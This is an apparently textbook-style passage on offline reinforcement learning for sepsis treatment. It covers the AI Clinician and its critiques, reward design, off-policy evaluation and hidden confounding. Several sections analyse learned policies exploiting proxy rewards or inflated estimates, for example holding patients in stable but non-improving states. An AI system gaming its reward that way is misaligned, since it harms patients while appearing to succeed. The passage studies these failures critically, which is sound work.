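Staying close to the data works best when current practice is acceptable and the harmful behaviour is rare in the log, as with the blocked slip road. If a hospital's doctors already overuse a drug, a learner that stays close to their practice will overuse it too. How close the learner should stay also depends on how wrong the reward is. A varied log and a weak penalty let it find better policies when the reward is good, but give it more ways to do harm when the reward is bad.

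## What have policies learned from intensive-care records done?

The vasopressor examples so far were invented, but researchers have also trained policies on the records of tens of thousands of real intensive-care patients. Much of this work concerns sepsis, where the best balance between fluids and vasopressors is uncertain and doctors' practice varies widely. The researchers tested their policies only on old records, so the evidence of harm consists of recommendations that clinicians consider dangerous, not cases in which patients were harmed.

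### The AI Clinician

The best-known of these policies is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, recorded in the public MIMIC-III database, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a second database covering 128 hospitals.

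They divided up to 72 hours of each stay, around the onset of sepsis, into four-hour steps. Each step was described by 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped similar steps into 750 states, and two more states stood for death and discharge. The action in each step combined the total volume of fluid with the highest vasopressor dose. Each treatment had five levels (none, or one of four dose ranges), giving 25 possible actions.

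The team counted how often each action led from one state to another, ignoring transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then used these frequencies to calculate the policy with the highest expected reward. The reward came only at the end of the record and was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The discount factor was 0.99 per step, so a late death counted almost as much as an early one.

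The team repeated this procedure 500 times with different clusterings. They estimated each policy's value on Boston patients left out of its training, and kept the policy whose estimate had the highest lower confidence limit.

In the second database, the estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' own decisions and 84.5 for the AI Clinician. If a stay lasts 14 steps, about the average in the Boston records, discounting shrinks the final reward from 100 to about 87, and the two values correspond to death rates of about 17% and 1.5%. The first is close to the hospital death rate in that database, 16.4%. The second would mean that better doses of fluids and vasopressors could save about nine in ten of the patients who died. That is hard to believe, especially since Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of work on new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce mortality.

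They also found that death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to the AI Clinician's recommendations, and rose as the difference grew. But doctors gave vasopressors only 17% of the time, so in many of the close matches the doctor must have given none and the policy recommended none. Patients who need no vasopressors are less ill to begin with, so confounding by severity could produce the same pattern even if the recommendations had no benefit. A second database doesn't remove this problem, because doctors in other hospitals also give more drugs to sicker patients.

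### Why no treatment seemed better than treatment

For comparison, the original study estimated the value of a policy that never gave either drug. In most of the 500 versions, this policy scored higher than the doctors. In a critique of the study, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation.

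The evaluation method gives most weight to patients whose doctors did what the policy would have done. For the no-drug policy, these are patients who received no drugs. Suppose 60 of 100 patients are mildly ill and receive no drugs, and 3 of them die. The other 40 are severely ill and all receive drugs, and 16 of them die. The death rate under the doctors' treatment is 19%, but the estimate for the no-drug policy is 5% because it comes only from the mildly ill patients. The log has no information about what would happen to the severely ill patients without drugs.

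Komorowski, Celi and colleagues give the same explanation in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to the critique, but argue that it doesn't apply to the AI Clinician, which recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. This shows that the AI Clinician doesn't simply withhold treatment. However, a policy can give more vasopressors on average and still differ from the doctors mainly in the most difficult cases, which would then have little weight in the estimate of its performance.

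Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the method. They used one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones, and 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. About 40% of these patients died. The best learned policy's estimated value corresponds to a death rate of roughly 30%.

They then compared the policy's recommendations with one patient's record. Between about hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was often dangerously low, below the recommended minimum of 65 mmHg, but the policy recommended no treatment.

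In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues object that this was a different model, trained on a small and unusual group of patients, and that one patient proves little. They add that the patient's actual doctors tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors. They suspect that something outside the data explains this and that the patient perhaps should not have been in the training data. The original study excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. If such patients remain in a log, a learner may copy decisions that had a different goal.

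The reply also defends the model's accuracy. When Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' policy, the model predicted a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. But this tests the model only on the policy that produced the data, so it could still be wrong about a new policy.

The AI Clinician could choose only treatments that doctors had used reasonably often. Even so, its recommended treatment was uncommon in nearly a third of the 750 states. In those 237 states, at most 5% of patients had received it.

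### Four hours in one step

Jeter and colleagues also criticise the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure may collapse, a doctor may start a vasopressor, and the pressure may recover. The average pressure for that step then looks normal, so the learner could conclude that patients with normal pressure benefit from vasopressors. The researchers' averaging hides the collapse, which is a confounder, from the learner even though the hospital recorded it.

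Komorowski and colleagues concede that four-hour steps are quite coarse. But coarse steps can't explain the untreated low blood pressure in the critique's own example, because that policy used one-hour steps.

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 MIMIC-III stays. They based each state on measurements from one interval and took the action from the next, so that a treatment could not affect the measurements meant to precede it. They also converted doses between step lengths to test every policy on the same patients.

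The table shows results on one-hour records for policies that used a fixed model of the doctors' decisions. The estimates are survival percentages. The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients an estimate depends on after weighting.

| Step length in training | Estimated survival (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 |
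| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 |

The doctors' figure was 94.1. The test set had about 2,750 stays, but each estimate depends on the equivalent of 50 patients or fewer, and the intervals overlap heavily. Across all their tests, Sun and Tang found policies with one-hour and two-hour steps the most stable and the best overall, but the pattern was different with another common training method. The results support trying shorter steps but don't show that four-hour steps caused the AI Clinician's problems. The learned doses also differed substantially from the doctors' doses at every step length, which Sun and Tang say may limit clinical use.

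### Is this reward hacking?

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call the sepsis case "the standard reward-hacking problem in offline RL" in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, a paper on treating chronic disease from the company Altitude. They argue that a learner rewarded only at the end will exploit any shortcut in the data, and that the main defence is frequent rewards based on how the disease works.

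The critique by Jeter and colleagues only partly supports this description. They write that the policy could "game the system" by acting differently from doctors in difficult cases, and they want short-term rewards. But their main explanations are a biased evaluation and a failure to separate the effects of drugs from those of the illness that led doctors to give them. Reward hacking in the sense used earlier requires a gap between proxy and goal, but the AI Clinician's reward was 90-day survival, which is close to the goal. If leaving low blood pressure untreated kills patients, a policy that does so would earn a low reward in practice, so the mistake would be in the estimate of its reward.

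The description fits better if reward hacking includes exploiting errors in an estimate. The team chose one policy out of 500 because its estimate was high, so any error that inflated the estimates also influenced the choice. This is Goodhart's law applied to the estimation gap. Jeter and colleagues also write that the evaluation's weighting shaped the training itself. But in the original method, the team used the weighting only to score finished policies, so confounding is a more likely reason for any learned tendency to withhold treatment from very sick patients.

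Singh and colleagues also write that the critique by Jeter and colleagues showed the policy was sensitive to how the researchers divided patients into states. Jeter and colleagues argued that the states were too crude to capture trends, but they did not test whether dividing patients differently changed the results.

Adding frequent rewards for blood pressure or laboratory results would not remove confounding, and it could create a gap between the reward and the intended goal where there was almost none.

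### Which deaths should count?

Even a reward based on survival needs a cut-off date. In the Boston data for the AI Clinician, 7.4% of patients died in intensive care, 11.3% died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days. A reward based on leaving intensive care alive would miss roughly three-fifths of the deaths within 90 days, and one based on leaving hospital alive would miss about two-fifths.

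Komorowski and colleagues chose 90 days because long-term survival matters to patients. They cite trials in which efforts to improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels did not help patients live longer, or made long-term survival worse. The second database did not record deaths after discharge, so they had to use death in hospital for that data.

In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) argue for judging the policy when the patient leaves intensive care. If a patient dies 60 days after discharge, the death may be unrelated to the policy's decisions, and a learner penalised for it might wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. This concern about noise is reasonable, but kidney damage from treatment in intensive care can also kill a patient weeks later, and a reward assigned at discharge would count that patient as a success.

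Nanayakkara (2022) points out in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* that many survivors return to hospital or die early. A simple reward for survival therefore treats a patient who leaves in good health the same as one who leaves very weak.

A reward that comes only at the end gives little indication of which dose helped. It is also noisy, because a strong patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment.

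Nanayakkara trained a policy on hourly records of 18,472 sepsis patients, with a reward of +1 for leaving intensive care alive and −1 for death. The learned values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, had a median above 0.75 for patients in their last 24 hours of life. The learner therefore rated many dying patients as if they were likely to survive. About 90% of the patients had survived, and the reward was correct for the stated goal, so the overrating is an estimation error. As Nanayakkara notes, the policy could still have ranked the treatments correctly, since a learner can overrate every option by the same amount.

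Nanayakkara's alternative keeps the goal of surviving the stay but adds information about risk at every step. A separate model estimates the hazard, $h(s,a)$, which is the probability of dying in the next hour. The value of an action is then

$$Q(s,a) = \left(1-h(s,a)\right)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

with a value of 1 for leaving intensive care alive and 0 for death. If the hazards over three hours are 1%, 2% and 1% and the patient then leaves, the value is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.96. These values separated survivors from non-survivors much better. But the hazard model learns from the same log, so if sicker patients received more drugs for reasons the log does not contain, it may still blame the drugs.

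### Rewards for better organ scores

Many designers add rewards during the stay. In *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) say that designers usually combine short-term rewards based on measures of how ill the patient is with long-term rewards based on survival or recovery.

For sepsis, Raghu and colleagues used the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24 in total, and lactate, which tends to rise in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the reward for each step as

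$$r = C_0\,\mathbb{1}[\text{SOFA}_{t+1}=\text{SOFA}_t>0] + C_1(\text{SOFA}_{t+1}-\text{SOFA}_t) + C_2\tanh(\text{Lac}_{t+1}-\text{Lac}_t)$$

with another +15 at the end for survival or −15 for death. The first term applies when the organ score is above zero and has not changed. The function tanh limits the effect of large changes in lactate by squeezing them into the range from −1 to 1.

Suppose the coefficients are $C_0=-0.025$, $C_1=-0.125$ and $C_2=-2$. If a patient's SOFA score rises from 8 to 10 and lactate rises from 2 to 3 mmol/L, the reward is

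$$0 - 0.125 \times 2 - 2\tanh(1) = -0.25 - 1.52 = -1.77$$

Most of the penalty comes from lactate. With these coefficients, a one-unit change in lactate counts as much as a 12-point change in SOFA, which is half the scale.

The formula can also give a higher total reward to a patient who gets worse and then recovers slowly than to one who stays stable. Suppose lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four, while SOFA stays at 8. The jump subtracts only 2.00, because tanh limits the penalty, while each fall adds 1.52. After subtracting 0.025 for each of the five steps, the total is about +4.0. If lactate had stayed at 2 throughout, the total would be −0.125. Even perfect data would not remove this flaw in the formula, but the example doesn't show that any learned policy has exploited it.

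Raghu and colleagues observed that their policy recommended lower doses of both drugs for the most severely ill patients. They suggested that this was because the log had too few such patients. Riachi and colleagues report another explanation, from Gottesman and colleagues. In the log, doctors treated severe sepsis aggressively, and those patients had high SOFA scores and therefore low rewards. The log had no similar patients who went untreated, so it contained no evidence that withholding treatment was worse. On this account, the main causes are confounding and a lack of support. Changing the reward to survival would not have been enough, because the patients who received aggressive treatment also died more often.

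Another approach is to train a model to predict death and reward the learner whenever the predicted risk falls. Riachi and colleagues point out that these predictions depend on how doctors treated the patients in the log. A condition can look low-risk because doctors respond to it quickly, as asthma did in the pneumonia records. A learner rewarded for moving patients into that condition may harm them if its policy leaves out the quick response.

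The NEWS2 early-warning score adds points for abnormal vital signs, including systolic blood pressure. It has a more direct weakness as a reward, because a vasopressor can improve the score by raising blood pressure.

### Shaping a reward without changing the goal

Designers can give frequent rewards without changing which policy is best. The method, called potential-based shaping, begins with a function $\Phi(s)$ that rates each state, for example by how healthy the patient appears. As Riachi and colleagues explain, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding

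$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

The reason is that the added rewards cancel. Over a stay of $T$ steps, they sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If we set $\Phi$ to zero for every final state, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. This term depends on the patient's condition at the start, which the policy cannot influence, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. A policy earns no net bonus when a patient deteriorates and then recovers, unlike in the lactate example.

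Raghu and colleagues' reward does not have this form. Without discounting, the SOFA change would have it, but the tanh term and the penalty for an unchanged score still would not.

Shaping can speed up learning by giving the learner some indication of progress at every step, but it cannot correct the original reward. In the earlier dose example, rewarding target blood pressure gives the high dose a value of 0.9 and the low dose 0.5. If the starting state has a potential of 0.3, shaping changes these values to 0.6 and 0.2. The high dose still has the higher value, even though it lowers survival. Shaping also adds no information about treatments missing from the log or about why doctors chose the treatments they did.

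### Paying for improvement

Xu and colleagues' system, medR, uses a language model to write rewards for treating sepsis, adjusting ventilators and setting dialysis doses. They designed it in response to two problems with simpler rewards.

One problem is a bonus for keeping a measurement within a fixed range, such as +1 whenever mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80 mmHg. Xu and colleagues warn that this encourages actions that directly raise blood pressure. The bonus is the same whether the patient is recovering or a vasopressor is holding the pressure up. The total also grows with time in the range, so with hourly steps, a patient who recovers and leaves after 24 hours earns 24 points, while one kept in the range by drugs for 72 hours earns 72.

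The other problem arises when designers simply add such bonuses to a reward for survival. According to Xu and colleagues, a learner can then collect the bonuses by keeping a patient in a "safe but non-improving state" without moving the patient towards discharge.

medR instead rewards changes in a health score, $\Phi$, and subtracts a cost for treatment:

$$R = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1)-\Phi(s_t,t)-\lambda\,C(a_t)$$

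$C(a_t)$ is the intensity of the treatment, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it is penalized. The health score gives less weight to old measurements and shrinks over time to discourage long stays. If we ignore the dependence on time and let $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping a patient at a health score of 8 gives a reward of −0.08 per step, while raising the score from 6 to 8 gives 1.92.

medR resembles potential-based shaping but has no underlying reward for survival. When the changes in the health score are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, so a patient's total reward depends only on the first and last scores and the penalty for treatment. If the last score were set to zero, as in standard shaping, the best policy would be to give no treatment. medR therefore depends on the last health score being a good proxy for recovery. Xu and colleagues use survival to choose among candidate rewards, checking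 which ones give higher totals to patients in the log who survived and whose organ function stayed stable. As with the arrhythmia drugs, a measure that predicts survival among past patients can still mislead once a policy optimises it.

They trained policies on each kind of reward and estimated their values from the records. Higher numbers are better.

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
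|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival reward only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Survival plus bonuses | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR (GPT-4) | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

For sepsis, medR's estimated score is 77% better than the doctors', but this doesn't mean that 77% fewer patients would die. Xu and colleagues scored every policy with a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so the scores only estimate how well each policy would do by that reward. The two language models may also make the same mistakes about which measurements matter.

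The evidence that simple bonuses lead policies to hold patients in a stable state is also indirect. Xu and colleagues infer this effect from low estimated values and from a poor match between such rewards and a measure of efficient treatment. They do not report a policy that kept patients in intensive care unnecessarily. In dialysis, where they cite low estimates as support, the values of −35.6 and −34.7 differ by only 0.9, while the confidence intervals are more than 30 points wide. Another version of medR scored −39.5. The formula makes the problem with the bonuses clear, but these results give little indication of how often it affects learned policies.

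### From advice to patients

Komorowski and colleagues describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that is far from ready to recommend doses directly to patients. They say it would first need prospective testing, in which doctors would treat new patients with the policy's advice and researchers would record what happened.

Advice can help or harm a patient only if a clinician acts on it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studies how clinicians respond to treatment recommendations, using the AI Clinician as its model, and examines whether doctors working with such a system can do better than doctors alone. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) study the less direct effects of advice on doctors' choices in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. A doctor might reject a dangerous recommendation or a good one, so the advice's effect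 on survival could be very different from the policy's estimated value.

A randomised trial could measure that effect. By the standard calculation, it would need about 5,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 90-day mortality from 18.9% to 16.9%. If the true effect were as large as the original estimates imply, fewer than 100 patients in each group would probably be enough.

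## Can a policy be checked on old records before it is used?

A trial of a treatment policy can need thousands of patients, and a hospital would want evidence that the policy is safe before starting the trial. Perera and colleagues note that testing learned policies on patients is currently rarely feasible because of the risk. Researchers instead use off-policy evaluation to estimate from old records how a policy would have performed. These estimates are often too uncertain to distinguish a learned policy from random dosing. Even an accurate estimate measures success by the logged reward, which may be the wrong reward.

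### How the estimators work

The direct method fits a model to the log and uses it to predict how the new policy would do. If the log has $n$ records and record $i$ begins in state $s_1^{(i)}$, the estimate is

$$\hat J_{\text{DM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_1^{(i)})\,\hat Q^\pi(s_1^{(i)},a)$$

In one version, fitted Q evaluation, the analyst learns $\hat Q^\pi$ from the consistency rule for action values, assuming the new policy makes every later decision. In another, the analyst builds a simulator from the log and runs the policy in it. Either way, the model must be accurate for the actions the new policy would take, including those doctors rarely took.

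Models that estimate a policy's value from old records can be far too optimistic. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used the records of 19,275 sepsis patients. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95. Over an average stay of 13 steps, discounting reduces the survival reward to about 51, which is the score of a policy that saves everyone. Their model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require no deaths and stays about half as long.

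Importance sampling relies on the outcomes that patients actually had. Each record gets a weight, which is larger if the new policy would have been more likely than the doctors to make the same decisions:

$$\rho_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat J_{\text{IS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,G_i$$

$T_i$ is the number of decisions in the record, and $G_i$ is the record's total discounted reward. The recommender example used the same kind of weight for a single decision. With several decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios for each decision.

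The estimate is right on average if the doctors had some chance of taking every action the new policy would take, the analyst knows those chances, and the state includes everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. But a few records with huge weights can dominate any one estimate. In the sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues got values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.

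Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat J_{\text{WIS}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i\,G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}$$

This estimate is a weighted average of patients' recorded rewards, so it can't fall outside their range. It relies on the same three assumptions and has some bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

Doubly robust estimation starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it. The analyst works backwards from the end of each record:

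$$\hat J_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left[r_t + \gamma \hat J_{t+1} - \hat Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio for step $t$ alone, and $\hat V(s_t)$ is the model's average value over the actions the new policy might take. The final estimate is the average of $\hat J_1$ over all records.

In the earlier dose log, doctors gave a high dose of vasopressor to 200 of 1,000 patients regardless of how ill they were, and 90% of those 200 reached the target blood pressure. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 95%. Each high-dose patient has a ratio of 1/0.2 = 5, and the results fall short of the prediction by 0.05 on average. The correction over all patients is 0.2 × 5 × (−0.05) = −0.05, which brings the estimate back to 90%. If the model had been right and the ratios wrong, the shortfall would have averaged zero, so the wrong ratios would not have biased the estimate. The estimate therefore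 needs only the model or the ratios to be right, but it still assumes that the log contains every confounder.

### How many records are left

Many learned treatment policies always give the same dose in a given state, so $\pi(a \mid s)$ is either 1 or 0, and one disagreement with the doctors reduces a record's weight to zero. Suppose the policy agrees with the doctors on 30% of steps, independently. About 24 of 10,000 five-step records would then match the policy throughout (10,000 × 0.3⁵), and fewer than one of 10,000 ten-step records would. With 80% agreement, about 1,070 of the ten-step records would match.

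Of the 3,855 test patients Gottesman and colleagues had in the sepsis data, only 25 on average had treatment that matched the learned policy. A policy that always gave the doctors' most common dose in each state, which is as close to the doctors as a fixed rule can get, matched 167. The patients who matched the learned policy also had unusually short records, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a short record has fewer chances for disagreement.

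The effective sample size measures how much data remains after weighting. Gottesman and colleagues count the records with non-zero weight. A common formula also takes unequal weights into account:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2}$$

If 25 records have equal weight and the rest have none, the count and the formula both give 25. If one record has a weight of 91 and nine others have a weight of 1, the count is 10 but the formula gives 1.2.

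The difference matters because of a common workaround that *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) describes. Analysts "soften" the policy so that it takes its preferred action with, say, 99% probability and spreads the remaining 1% over the others. With 25 possible doses, every record then has some weight. But each disagreement still makes the weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would, so the estimate may depend on the same few patients as before.

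Some records are also incomplete. In sepsis data covering the first 48 hours after onset, for example, some patients leave before the 48 hours are up. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) compares estimates from complete records alone with estimates that reweight those records to make up for the incomplete ones. The reweighted estimates were higher in most cases, as one would expect if the patients who left early were doing well.

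### An accurate estimate of the wrong reward

All of these methods score a policy by the reward in the log. If that reward is wrong, even a perfect estimate will favor the wrong policy. In the dose log, where importance sampling is exact, each of the 200 high-dose patients has a weight of 5. The high dose beats the doctors' practice by 90% to 58% when scored on target pressure, but loses by 72.5% to 78.5% when the same patients, with the same weights, are scored on survival. More patients or a better estimator would not reverse the ranking on target pressure.

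Converting the estimate into a death rate doesn't solve the problem. *DeepEN* (2025), on tube feeding in intensive care, fits a curve relating estimated value to mortality among patients treated under their doctors' policy, then uses it to convert a new policy's value into a predicted death rate. This assumes that patients with the same value have the same risk of death whichever policy guided their treatment. In the dose log, a similar conversion from pressure to survival predicted that 83.7% of patients would survive on the high dose, when only 72.5% would.

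### When random doses beat the doctors

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested how far evaluations of sepsis policies can be trusted. They compared ten policies on MIMIC-III records: four from offline reinforcement learning, one that imitated the doctors, and five simple rules that ignored the patient's condition. They scored each policy on nine measures, in 13 groups of patients, with three rewards and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. The rewards were survival in hospital, the formula based on SOFA and lactate, and one based on the NEWS2 early-warning score.

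The table gives some of the estimates from weighted importance sampling on the whole test set. Higher values are better, and the doctors' row shows the average reward in the records.

| Policy | Survival | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 61.54 | 9.47 | −4.39 |
| Random doses | 86.80 | 16.26 | −3.84 |
| No drugs | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Maximum dose | −89.05 | −12.25 | −4.62 |
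| Imitation of the doctors | 86.66 | 15.49 | −4.22 |
| Deep Q-network | 87.62 | 12.41 | −3.79 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 89.37 | 13.84 | −4.10 |

Random doses score higher than the doctors on all three rewards. With NEWS2 they also beat conservative Q-learning, but that gap means little because conservative Q-learning's score varied by ±1.43 between training runs. The estimate for the imitation policy is also suspect. A program that copies the doctors should score about as well as they do, but its estimate on the survival reward is 25 points higher, which would mean almost no patients died.

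The estimate for giving no drugs, 84.29, suggests what went wrong. The records cover up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, and a survivor with a full record of 18 steps earns the same amount, 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.29. The estimate therefore appears to depend almost entirely on survivors with full records, and perhaps on just one patient. A policy that chose between no drugs and the maximum dose by coin toss got the same estimate.

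Luo and colleagues point out that the largest weights tend to come from decisions the doctors were unlikely to make, where the model of the doctors' decisions was least accurate. Recalibrating the model's probabilities didn't help, and some of the simple rules still beat the doctors.

The doubly robust estimator ranked the policy of giving everyone the maximum dose second out of ten under all three rewards. Weighted importance sampling had ranked that policy last under the survival reward. Luo and colleagues conclude that doubly robust methods may suffer from both sets of errors when both of their parts are inaccurate. However, they trained the model part on the doctors' next actions, so it predicts the effect of one new dose followed by usual care. The result is therefore better evidence against this version than against doubly robust estimation in general.

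The choice of reward also changed which algorithm looked best. Judged by the number of measures won, the deep Q-network did best with NEWS2 and conservative Q-learning with survival, while imitation beat all four reinforcement-learning methods with SOFA and lactate. Luo and colleagues also found that conservative Q-learning beat imitation on nearly every measure in one group of patients, whose NEWS2 scores fell quickly but unevenly. They see this as a sign that reinforcement learning could help particular patients. But with 12 subgroups and such unreliable estimators, this result could easily have arisen by chance.

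Standard off-policy evaluation assumes a fixed reward, so a policy's high score under one reward doesn't show that this reward is better than another. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) makes this point about policies trained on different rewards.

The NEWS2 reward would be a poor guide even with a perfect estimator, because it can be higher for a patient who dies early than for one who survives. It subtracts the patient's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, at every step, and subtracts another 1 if the patient dies. A patient with a score of 0.25 who survives all 18 steps earns −4.14, while a patient with a score of 0.6 who dies after three steps earns −2.76.

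### Advice on choosing a policy

Tang and Wiens tested evaluation methods under much better conditions, in a sepsis simulator where they could calculate every policy's true value. They trained 96 policies with different settings and compared each method's ranking of them with the true ranking, using rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match.

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 |
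| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Simulator learned from the log | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, with fitted Q evaluation | 0.64 |

The doubly robust method did worse than either of its parts. The values that the learning algorithm assigned to its policies were almost useless, with a correlation below 0.3. Fitted Q evaluation requires a new series of models for each policy, so Tang and Wiens suggest a two-stage procedure that needs less computation. Weighted importance sampling first cuts the number of policies, for example from 96 to 24, and fitted Q evaluation then ranks those that remain. In their tests, this procedure chose policies at least as good as those chosen by fitted Q evaluation alone.

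All four methods usually ranked the best policy in their top five, but not always first. This supports using them to shortlist policies for closer examination rather than to pick a single winner. The main experiments were also favourable in other ways. They used 10,000 simulated patients who had received random treatment, so there was no confounding and every treatment was common. The reward was survival, so there was no proxy gap. The high correlations are therefore little evidence of how well the methods would work on a hospital log with a questionable reward.

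Gottesman and colleagues recommend considering only treatments that doctors have used often enough to evaluate and policies that stay fairly close to current practice. Researchers should look at how the weights are distributed and report the effective sample size. They should also ask clinicians to examine every stage of the work, from the states and the reward to the finished policy.

In one of their experiments, the learned policy depended heavily on how the patients' states were defined. They grouped patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the procedure four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%.

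In their later guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues give readers of such studies three questions to ask. Did the program have all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions? How much data did the evaluation really use? Will the policy do what its designers intended once it is in use? Even if the first two answers are good, the policy may not do what its designers intended, because they may have chosen the wrong reward.

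### Allowing for factors nobody recorded

Different estimators can agree and all be wrong. In the earlier treatment log, which did not record severity, 85% of the 560 treated patients survived. The direct method and every form of importance sampling would predict 85% survival if everyone were treated, but the true figure is 76%. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises researchers to use agreement between estimators as a diagnostic, not as an excuse to ignore the estimators' shared assumptions.

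Sensitivity analysis measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn a result. One common approach assumes that the confounder multiplies or divides the odds of treatment implied by a patient's recorded information by at most $\Gamma$. If $\Gamma = 1$, there is no hidden confounding.

Suppose $\Gamma = 2$ in the treatment log. Among treated patients, 15% died. The untreated patients might have been sicker, so up to 30% of them could have died if treated. Among untreated patients, 30.5% died, so as few as 15.2% of the treated patients might have died without treatment. The worst case for the treatment combines these:

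| Limit, $\Gamma$ | Lowest survival if everyone is treated | Highest survival if nobody is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 69.5% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 78.1% |
| 3 | 71.8% | 80.9% |

The treatment still looks slightly better at $\Gamma = 2$, but at 3 it might be harmful. In this invented log, severity actually changed the odds by a factor of up to about 5. An analyst who thought a limit of 2 was generous would therefore have approved a harmful treatment. The analyst can't determine the right limit from the records and has to rely on knowledge of how doctors make decisions.

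The problem grows with each decision. If a hidden factor changes each decision's ratio by a factor of 1.2, it can change the weight of a ten-step record by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, found that even a little confounding at every decision can heavily bias the estimates. They developed worst-case bounds for cases where the hidden factor mainly affects one decision. In simulations of sepsis treatment and of therapy for autistic children, these bounds exposed some unreliable results and confirmed others. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) addresses the related problem of learning a policy when confounders are missing from the records.

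These bounds apply to the logged reward. A policy that raises blood pressure could pass the analysis at any $\Gamma$ and still lower survival.

### Checks that can expose a wrong reward

The most direct way to check a policy on old records is to score it on an outcome that was not used in training. Scoring the dose policy on survival immediately showed the harm. For a policy trained on survival in hospital, designers might look at deaths within 90 days, kidney function or readmissions. The result still depends on the effective sample size and on hidden confounders. If the designers use the new outcome to choose among hundreds of policies, it becomes part of what they are optimising and is no longer an independent check.

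Some studies, such as the AI Clinician study, plot death rates against the difference between the doctors' doses and the policy's. Gottesman and colleagues drew these graphs for a learned policy, random doses and no treatment, and found similar U-shaped curves with the lowest death rates at zero difference. For vasopressors, they couldn't tell the three policies apart. Most doses the policies could recommend were small compared with the largest doses doctors gave, so the curves mainly showed that sicker patients received more drugs.

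*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* uses a regression version of this comparison. One of its outcomes is the time until a patient's circulation is stable without vasopressors. The paper presents the results as associations, not as evidence that following the policy would help.

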